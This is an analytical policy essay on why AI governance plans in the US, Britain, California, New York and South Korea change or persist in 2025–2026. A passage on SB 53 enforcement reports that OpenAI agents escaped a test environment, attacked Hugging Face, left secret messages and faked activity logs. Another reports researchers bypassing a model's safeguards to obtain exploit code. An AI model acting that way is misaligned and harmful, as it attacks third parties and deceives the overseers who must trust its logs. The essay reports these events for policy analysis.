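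The table lines up the departures at the American testing office with the policy changes around them.

| Departure | What changed before | What changed after |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly, February 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's AI order | Lutnick renamed the institute and changed its tasks in June |
| Burns, April 2026 | Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out | Three more developers signed agreements in May; Trump gave the NSA the main role in testing for hacking in June |
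| Fall, July 2026 | Officials reportedly told the office in June to stop publishing its findings | The office published no test results after 23 July |

Kelly's departure looks like an effect of the change of policy, since she had helped write the order that Trump had just revoked. The reported order to stop publishing also came before Fall's resignation, as Senator Budd's office posted his letter about it more than three weeks earlier. Fall may have left because of the order, for unrelated reasons, or because he had only agreed to stay briefly. Burns is the only director whose removal came before a large loss for his office. He had worked inside two frontier developers and might have made a stronger case against moving the work to the NSA, but this is speculation, and the new agreements in May count against it.

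British figures also don't fit well with turnover as the explanation. Total civil service turnover was just under 13% in 2023/24, among the highest rates in years, according to The Independent. Markson (2026) reports in *Civil Service Statistics* that it fell to a five-year low in 2025/26, even though departures under voluntary exit schemes rose from 615 to 2,690. Ministers postponed the AI bill for the second time that same year. These averages cover more than half a million people, so turnover in the teams working on AI may have been very different. About a third of senior officials left or changed roles in 2022–23, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*.

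The simplest data for separating cause from effect would be monthly staff numbers for each team, set beside the dates of decisions about its work. Turnover may have caused ministers to drop a plan if people left before the decision, but not if they left afterwards. The dates can still mislead, because officials often see a cancellation coming and find another job first.

Researchers could avoid this problem by studying departures unrelated to policy, such as those due to illness, a partner's new job or retirement at a fixed age. If plans stall after those departures too, turnover itself does damage. Researchers could also compare teams that faced the same change of policy but lost different numbers of people, much as Akhtari and her colleagues compared towns.

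Researchers would have to check what each departing official handed over to learn whether losing institutional memory matters separately from losing staff. A list of the official's unfinished tasks, with the name of the person responsible for each a month after the departure, would usually be enough. For the American testing office, a monthly count of tests since 2024, including unpublished ones, would also help. If the count stayed steady while publication stopped, the office still has the people and knowledge to test models and lacks only permission to publish.

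## New facts, lobbying and disagreement about goals

Trump called off the signing of an AI order on 21 May 2026, then signed almost the same order twelve days later. Elections and staff departures cannot explain this, because he was president throughout and had mostly the same advisers. Other possible explanations are that the technology changed, companies pressed for changes, or people in power wanted something else.

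Each of these causes would leave different evidence. If new facts drove the rewriting, officials should have learned something about AI between the two versions. If lobbying drove it, the text should have moved towards what companies had asked for. If disagreement about goals drove it, the outcome should have depended on which advisers had the president's attention, even when the facts stayed the same.

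### Where the order came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected partners for defensive use. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more partners. The White House did not scrutinise OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests by OpenAI and the British institute found that model almost as capable.

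Officials spent weeks negotiating an order in response and disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. The agencies also competed for the work. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was already leading much of the response to Mythos.

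Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft order. Developers could voluntarily share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before giving them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The draft ruled out any mandatory licensing.

### The cancelled signing

Trump had invited technology executives to the White House for the signing, and some were already travelling when he cancelled it. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

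The best-supported account is that the intervention came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a *Politico* story cited by Kahn, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and slow releases. He also warned that a later administration could make it compulsory.

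The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are disputed. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke with Trump between the evening before the planned signing and the next morning. Musk called such reports false and wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Semafor reported that the objectors found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office.

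Trump may have needed little persuading from Sacks. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation. *Politico* also reported that some chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies, which is another possible reason for cancelling the event.

The industry was divided too. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order, while other companies reportedly wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. More than sixty of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just urged him in an open letter to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release.

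### What changed in twelve days

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models were becoming more powerful and that the White House could not delay an order forever. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump approved the order that night, once he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed it the next day without a ceremony. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said it reflected Trump's "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry".

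In the signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump cut the maximum period of government access from the draft's 90 days to 30. He also added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. The lobbying firm BGR concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the two versions were "substantially the same".

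The ban on licensing appears word for word in both the draft that leaked in May and the signed order, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* presented it as a feature of the signed version. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for that wording. If so, they must have succeeded before the leak.

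The companies wanted the review cut from 90 days to 14, and Trump cut it to 30, about four-fifths of the reduction they sought. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait more than 30 days for a model, because the period ends when trusted partners receive it. Sacks also lost on his main worries, since the government still sets the standard for which models count and a later president can still make the process compulsory. Sean Cooksey of BGR thought that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

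New facts explain why the White House wanted an order at all, since Trump's policy before Mythos was mostly to remove rules on developers. But they do not explain the shorter review. Published accounts attribute that to complaints from Sacks and the companies, and none mentions anything officials learned about the models in those twelve days.

### The export controls

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

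The department did not publish its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely legal basis as the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never this broadly.

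The order's ban on licensing could not prevent this, because it covers only what that section of the order authorises. A separate Just Security article had argued that the ban gave up little, since a president cannot create a licensing system without a statute. Within ten days, the department had apparently found such a statute for two of the most capable models in the world.

A new report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same. It later tested eight weaker models, and all of them reproduced the exploit code, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).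 Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so rivals could check it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later Lutnick wrote to tell the company it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic in turn promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass them, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with other companies on a common voluntary standard.

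Some observers suspected a different motive because the reaction to a disputed finding was so large. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not that frightened by the model and were using the law against a company they disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the lighter treatment of GPT-5.5 make this plausible. But the department lifted the controls after 18 days, once it had a technical fix, and the government soon made demands of OpenAI as well. Without seeing the directive, outsiders cannot tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

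### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, about twenty according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July.

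By then, some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies that had counted on Trump's promise of few rules now faced decisions about individual models under rules they could not read. This suggests that the industry did not simply get what it lobbied for.

The rules meant to settle this were due on 1 August. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the White House says it finished the voluntary framework that day, but it did not publish the text, the names of the participating companies or the legal authority for it. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four government bodies for the records on 1 September. In that lawsuit, officials agreed to release records and then withheld key documents.

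Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from the order, company statements and the press. The NSA's test for which models the framework covers is classified, so a developer may not know the threshold until it has crossed it. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get early access. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse came without new money and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any for 2027.

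In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) still asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An industry source had raised the last question with Axios in May. It became urgent in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute, a request it soon reversed. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework required the request, allowed it or had nothing to do with it.

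### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, an argument he had made in full in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licence. But companies had seen from the export controls what could happen to them, OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request two weeks later, and officials then approved the wider release. He argues that a company in that position has little choice about a "voluntary" process. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, had reached much the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

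The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers, but its main example is ambiguous. OpenAI had supported the order before the export controls and was already working with the government, so it might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. A developer refusing a request and releasing its model on schedule would settle the matter, but there is no public example of that.

The system also lacks the parts of a licence that protect the applicant, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, so it is less formal than a licence but no easier for companies to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Both complaints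 can be fair, because a secret and informal process can put a lot of pressure on companies without assuring the public that anyone has tested a model well.

### Which explanation fits which change

| Decision | New facts | Lobbying | Disagreement about goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an order, spring 2026 | Strong: Mythos showed what models could do to computer networks | Mixed: some developers were in favour | Strong: officials disagreed about licensing and who should lead |
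| Cancelling the signing, 21 May | None reported | Strong for Sacks, disputed for Musk and Zuckerberg | Strong: Trump disliked regulation |
| Cutting 90 days to 30, 2 June | None reported | Strong: companies had asked for 14 | Some: the aides who wanted an order needed Trump's consent |
| Export controls, 12 June | Real, but of disputed importance | None reported | Possible: the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic |
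| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | A more capable model | Poor: OpenAI wanted a general launch | Some: security took priority over speed |

Lobbying explains the shorter review period well, but it explains much less of the other changes. Disagreement about goals played a part in nearly all of them. Trump wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, and he also wanted American networks to survive models like Mythos. His advisers could push him towards either aim, and he listened to both sides within the same fortnight. An administration that has two aims and hasn't agreed which comes first will probably keep revising its plans even if nobody lobbies it.

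### The argument from adaptation

Some rewriting may simply be good policy. If AI changes quickly, a government that sticks to an old plan could be protecting the public against last year's models. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities change faster than governments can write rules.
2. Rules written for older models miss new dangers or burden harmless products.
3. Governments can correct this only by replacing their plans.
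4. The replacement will suit the new facts better.

The events of 2026 support the first premise. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Trump signed the order in June and officials finished the framework in August. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out while officials were still writing it. But the Commerce Department used a 2018 statute to act within three days of Fable 5's release. Governments can act quickly when they already have the power, which is a reason to keep broad powers in place.

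The second premise is true of thresholds but much less true of duties. Biden's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A count of operations is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack, so the threshold might have needed changing by 2026. But the duty to tell the government about training plans and safety test results would still have been useful in the spring of 2026, because it would have given officials a legal right to information about Mythos, though not access to it.

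The third premise is the weakest, because a government can revise part of a plan to keep up with new models and leave the rest alone. Biden's order required the commerce secretary to update the threshold regularly. Trump's order requires agencies to "develop and maintain" the test of hacking ability and lets the NSA change the cutoff.

An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that rules must adapt but concludes that government should stay out of vetting. It argues that industry standards improve with experience, whereas government licensing could "calcify" and protect large companies from new competitors. The worry about competition is reasonable, since a month's delay is harder on a small developer than a big one. But industry standards can also come late. When Amazon reported its finding, the industry had no common way to judge how serious it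 was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google afterwards. It would score how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to use in an attack.

The fourth premise depends on whether the people writing a new plan have studied the old one. If they have not, they may repeat its mistakes or drop the parts that worked. Frequent replacement makes old plans harder to learn from, because a plan that lasts a year leaves little evidence about whether it worked. The argument from adaptation therefore justifies frequent changes to thresholds and tests, but gives much less support to replacing the duties or the body that carries them out.

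### A test for revisions

Officials who revise a plan honestly should be able to say publicly what the old plan achieved, why it fell short, and which of its duties carry over. Describing the results shows that they looked at them, and explaining the shortfall lets others judge whether the new plan fixes the problem. Companies and agencies also need to know which work to continue. Anyone can apply this test with the documents alone, without knowing the officials' motives.

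The June order should be compared with the plans in force before it, which did not include the May draft. Trump never signed that draft and nobody had promised anything in it, so cutting 90 days to 30 was part of a negotiation and broke no commitment. The order added to, and partly replaced, the Commerce Department's testing agreements with five developers, three of which had signed only weeks earlier. The Congressional Research Service observed that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order.

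The order fails on achievements, because Trump credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden imposed and mentions none of the testing that officials had done since 2024. It partly passes on shortcomings. Trump refers to "new national security considerations", and AI does raise these, but he identifies no fault in the existing arrangements. The order fails on duties that carry over, because developers could not tell from it whether the NSA's access would replace the testing office's access or add to it.

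Kahn reported that the testing office's staff do not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' expertise in hacking. That is a sound reason to involve the NSA. A single paragraph could have explained this gap, listed the office's tests and confirmed that the existing agreements still applied, without revealing anything secret.

Executive orders rarely include such a paragraph, so its absence here is not unusual, but other documents show that it can be done. When the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, it gave its reasons, chiefly the missing standards, and the European Parliament and the Council then kept the duties but changed the dates. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 episode explains how the bypass worked and what the company changed. It is less clear about continuity, because it doesn't distinguish existing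 work from new proposals in its four promises to the government.

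## Commitments fixed in law

Anthropic can withdraw its four promises to the government at any time, but a legislature can turn a promise into a duty that lasts until a majority votes to end it. Such a law constrains later governments as well as the one that passes it, which sometimes has good reason to constrain itself.

### Why a government would bind itself

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argues that a government can choose the best available action at every step and still end up with a bad result. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. Its best policy is to announce that it will never pay for dams there, which would keep people away if they believed it. But people can see that any sensible government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would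 have avoided this.

A plan that is best when a government makes it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. It can arise without lobbyists, elections or forgetful officials. Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agreed on the goal and that officials knew what their actions would do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the problem arises even under these assumptions, whereas complaints about a greedy despot are easy to understand.

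An AI example with invented numbers works the same way. A government promises to block any model that fails a safety test. Releasing a model brings $60 million in benefits, including $40 million in profit for the developer. Releasing a model that would fail the test also does $50 million of harm to other people. Careful safety work costs the developer $10 million and raises the chance of passing from 50% to 90%.

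A developer that believes the promise to block failing models does the safety work, because its expected profit is then $26 million, compared with $20 million if it skips the work. Society's expected gain is $44 million. If the model fails anyway, releasing it would still do $10 million more good than harm, so a minister who considers only that model allows the release. A developer that expects this makes $40 million whether or not its model passes, so it skips the work and saves the $10 million cost. Half its models then fail, and society's expected gain drops to $35 million.

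The minister would do best, at $45 million, by making a promise that developers believe and then breaking it, but that works only until developers notice. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended simple rules, so that anyone can see when one is broken, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. They suggested laws that take effect only after a two-year delay.

The argument depends on the rule being a good one. If a failed model did only $5 million of harm, society would gain more without the rule ($57.5 million) than with it ($44 million).

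### Why some reforms last

A statute can also weaken after it passes. Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, follows major American reforms after Congress enacted them and argues that reforms last when they break up the old network of committees, agencies and interest groups around a policy and create new interests that depend on the change. Like most AI safety laws, the reforms in the book benefit the general public without a powerful group behind them, and Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that this is the hardest kind of reform.

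Airline deregulation in 1978 fits the theory well. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines then spent heavily on new networks that made sense only in an open market. Within a few years the agency was gone and few companies wanted it back. The tax reform of 1986 did not last as well. Congress closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but the committees that had granted the loopholes kept their power and soon granted new ones.

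Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's effort to streamline government, observes in the book review *Reinventing Reform* that leaders are often out of power before their reforms produce benefits. A law therefore needs other defenders by then. President Lyndon Johnson counted on pensioners to protect Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and they did. Some of Medicare's sponsors also hoped it would lead to similar coverage for other groups, but Patashnik and Zelizer point out that it did not. The groups that gain from a law defend the benefits they have, but they may do little to extend them.

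### American statutes that outlived a president

Agencies still publish lists of their AI uses partly because Congress required them to in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. This is weak evidence of what statutes can do, because Trump's 2020 executive order also required the lists and nobody has revoked it.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the White House budget office to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, his officials could rewrite the memo, but the law still required them to have one. This is probably one reason many of the old memo's duties reappeared in the new one, though Trump's advisers may have wanted some of them anyway.

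The legal requirements survived, but the government met them late or poorly. The memo was due in September 2021 under the Act, and the budget office issued it thirty months late. The lists had grown to more than 1,700 uses across the government by December 2024, but GAO had audited an earlier set and found most of those lists faulty. Congress set no penalty for a bad list. Patashnik's theory suggests that nobody has fixed this because no company or agency would lose money without the lists, though a few researchers and journalists would miss them.

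The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons. It created several bodies, including a White House office to coordinate AI research, a committee of agencies and an advisory committee of outside experts. The office's first director, Lynne Parker, started under Trump and stayed under Biden until August 2022. The advisory committee reports to the president and Congress, but it has less influence because the Act requires neither to reply.

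Congress also gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published it on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late. Trump's action plan kept the framework but told NIST to remove certain topics from it. By then outsiders had come to rely on it. Texas, for example, gives companies that follow it a defence under the state's own AI law. The framework has stronger support than anything else the Act produced, and companies would object if it disappeared.

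No statute created the American testing office, so officials did not need to ask Congress before renaming it, changing its tasks and reportedly stopping it from publishing results.

### California's SB 53

The main American law on frontier models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It replaced SB 1047, a stronger bill also written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

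SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new model before releasing it, including the results of risk assessments;
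- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* sets out most of these duties. The law also protects employees who report dangers. According to California Assembly staff's analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

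SB 53 turned the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty, with a penalty for ignoring it. A company can still loosen its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company also largely decides what it can be punished for, because it writes its own framework and can promise little.

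### What enforcement there has been

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. A state emergency official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, found that three of the law's four types of incident did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

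The agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the research group METR, so they probably did deceive OpenAI. The exclusion may not apply, because they were being tested on hacking, not deception. The state and the company could still dispute for years whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the attack may have met the definition, but this is far from clear.

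Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, but the earlier bill's audits would at least have brought in an auditor before the attack.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found.

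The suit supports the Australian argument that general laws can apply to AI. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and SB 53 was meant to give officials information earlier. By early December, nobody had announced a penalty under SB 53 itself.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies obey the law. People cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check.

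Still, SB 53 has begun to gain the defenders it needs under Patashnik's theory. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. A company that already pays to comply has a reason to want its rivals bound too. Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

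Newsom also ordered state agencies in September to recommend rules on matters such as mandatory outside verification, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations were due on 16 November, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor can cancel the order alone but would need the legislature to repeal SB 53, so California will soon provide a fair comparison of an executive order and a statute.

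### New York and the federal attempts to override the states

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The version legislators had passed in June would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated a weaker version that resembled California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

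Congress can override a state law by passing a statute and a court can strike it down, but a president can do neither alone. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left the provision out.

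In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses notes that California's laws are among its targets. But when he wrote in November 2026, SB 53 was still in force and Congress had not passed a law to replace it.

The threat may have had less visible effects. Hochul signed the weakened RAISE Act less than two weeks after Trump's order, but negotiations had begun earlier, so industry lobbying and a wish to match California explain the changes at least as well. Legislators elsewhere may also have dropped bills they expected to defend in court, though nobody can count those bills.

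California's legislators wrote SB 53 with a future federal law in mind. The state's emergency services office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer would then report only once, and its duty to report would continue under federal law.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law has survived greater political upheaval. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The Act merged nineteen bills, and almost every member present voted for it. Lee Jae-myung of the rival party won the presidency in June 2025. His government wrote the detailed rules and brought the Act into force on schedule on 22 January 2026.

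Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label some of its output. Companies that provide "high-impact" systems, in areas such as health care and hiring, must manage risks and allow for human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and monitor for incidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

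The government has promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. This gives companies time to learn the rules, but it also postpones the duties in practice, even though their legal start date stays the same.

| Law | Start | Main duties for frontier developers | Largest fine | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No announced penalty |
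| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models; monitor for incidents | 30 million won, about $20,000 | No fines during the grace period |

### Britain's Climate Change Act

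These AI laws are too new to show whether a statute can make governments keep a promise for decades. Britain's Climate Change Act has an eighteen-year record. Labour introduced it, and all but a handful of MPs voted for it in 2008.

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 set a target for 2050 and made ministers set a "carbon budget", a legal limit on the country's total emissions, for each five-year period until then. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years ahead, so the government that sets it is rarely the one that has to meet it. They must also have policies that will enable the country to meet its budgets. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget, and ministers who choose a different level must publish their reasons. Every June the committee reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must reply by 15 October.

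Eight prime ministers from two parties have governed under the Act. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and emissions in the third, which ended in 2022, were about 15% below the limit. By 2024 emissions were roughly half their 1990 level. The Act was not the only cause, since the pandemic reduced emissions in the third period, and European rules and a carbon tax helped drive coal out of electricity generation. Future budgets will be harder to meet, and the committee has repeatedly warned that credible plans cover well under half of the cuts still needed.

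The Act has been most useful when ministers wanted to retreat. George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, disliked the fourth carbon budget and secured a review in 2014. The committee found no change in circumstances that would justify a looser limit, and the government kept the budget. After campaigners sued, the High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's strategy did not adequately explain how it would meet the budgets, and in 2024 it found the replacement plan unlawful too. Nobody could have brought such a case over Trump's AI orders, which rule out enforcement in court.

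The arrangement has weak points. The committee went about two years without a permanent chair after 2023. In the same period Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol cars by five years. The Act allowed this because it fixes total emissions and leaves the policies to ministers.

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, arguing that its targets make energy more expensive. Reform UK also wants to abandon the 2050 target. So it is unclear whether the Act produced the parties' long agreement or lasted only because they agreed. Patashnik's theory suggests that wind farm owners, grid companies and their workers will defend the Act. Even if they fail, Badenoch would have to win an election and then a vote in Parliament to repeal it.

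Climate law can limit carbon dioxide in tonnes, but the danger of an AI model has no comparable unit, so a legislature cannot set a budget for it. It could still create an independent committee and require ministers to respond to its reports. The American advisory committee on AI has independent experts, but the government does not have to respond to its reports.

### When law fixes a mistake in place

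The main objection to binding laws is that legislators may bind everyone to the wrong rule. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma because governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The compute threshold, for example, can become outdated. If developers need half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, then after three years they could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with an eighth of that, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

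SB 53's definition of an incident was out of date within seven months of taking effect. But a vaguer law would have had drawbacks too, because companies need to know what they must report, and officials with wide discretion can give in to pressure. A legislature can instead make the duty to report hard to remove and its details easier to change.

Review clauses are the mildest remedy. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to advise legislators each year, starting by January 2027, on which developers the law should cover, but legislators can ignore the advice. Legislatures can also amend laws without using a review clause, as the European Union did when it delayed parts of its AI Act.

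Technical details are quicker to change when the law delegates them to ministers. South Korea set its compute threshold in a government decree, so ministers can change it without a new Act, but they could also raise it so high that it covers no one. Britain's Climate Change Act limits that risk by requiring ministers to take the Climate Change Committee's advice and get Parliament's approval before changing the 2050 target. In 2019 ministers used this power to raise the target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. An AI law could let ministers tighten a threshold alone but require outside advice and a parliamentary vote to loosen it.

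Legislators can also write the response to changing circumstances into the rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that always require the same action from rules that set out different responses in advance. For AI, a law might allow a model that fails only a hacking test to be released to people who defend computer networks while its developer fixes the problem. Ministers would have flexibility in a foreseeable case, and developers would still know that they could not negotiate an exemption from the test.

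An expiry date is the most reliable way to remove bad rules, but it also removes good ones unless somebody renews them. The 2022 statute's requirement that agencies list their AI uses lasts only five years, so it ends around the start of 2028. The National AI Initiative ends in January 2031. Both have stayed in force so far because Congress hasn't repealed them, but it will have to vote to keep either one past those dates.

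## Reporting, review and audit

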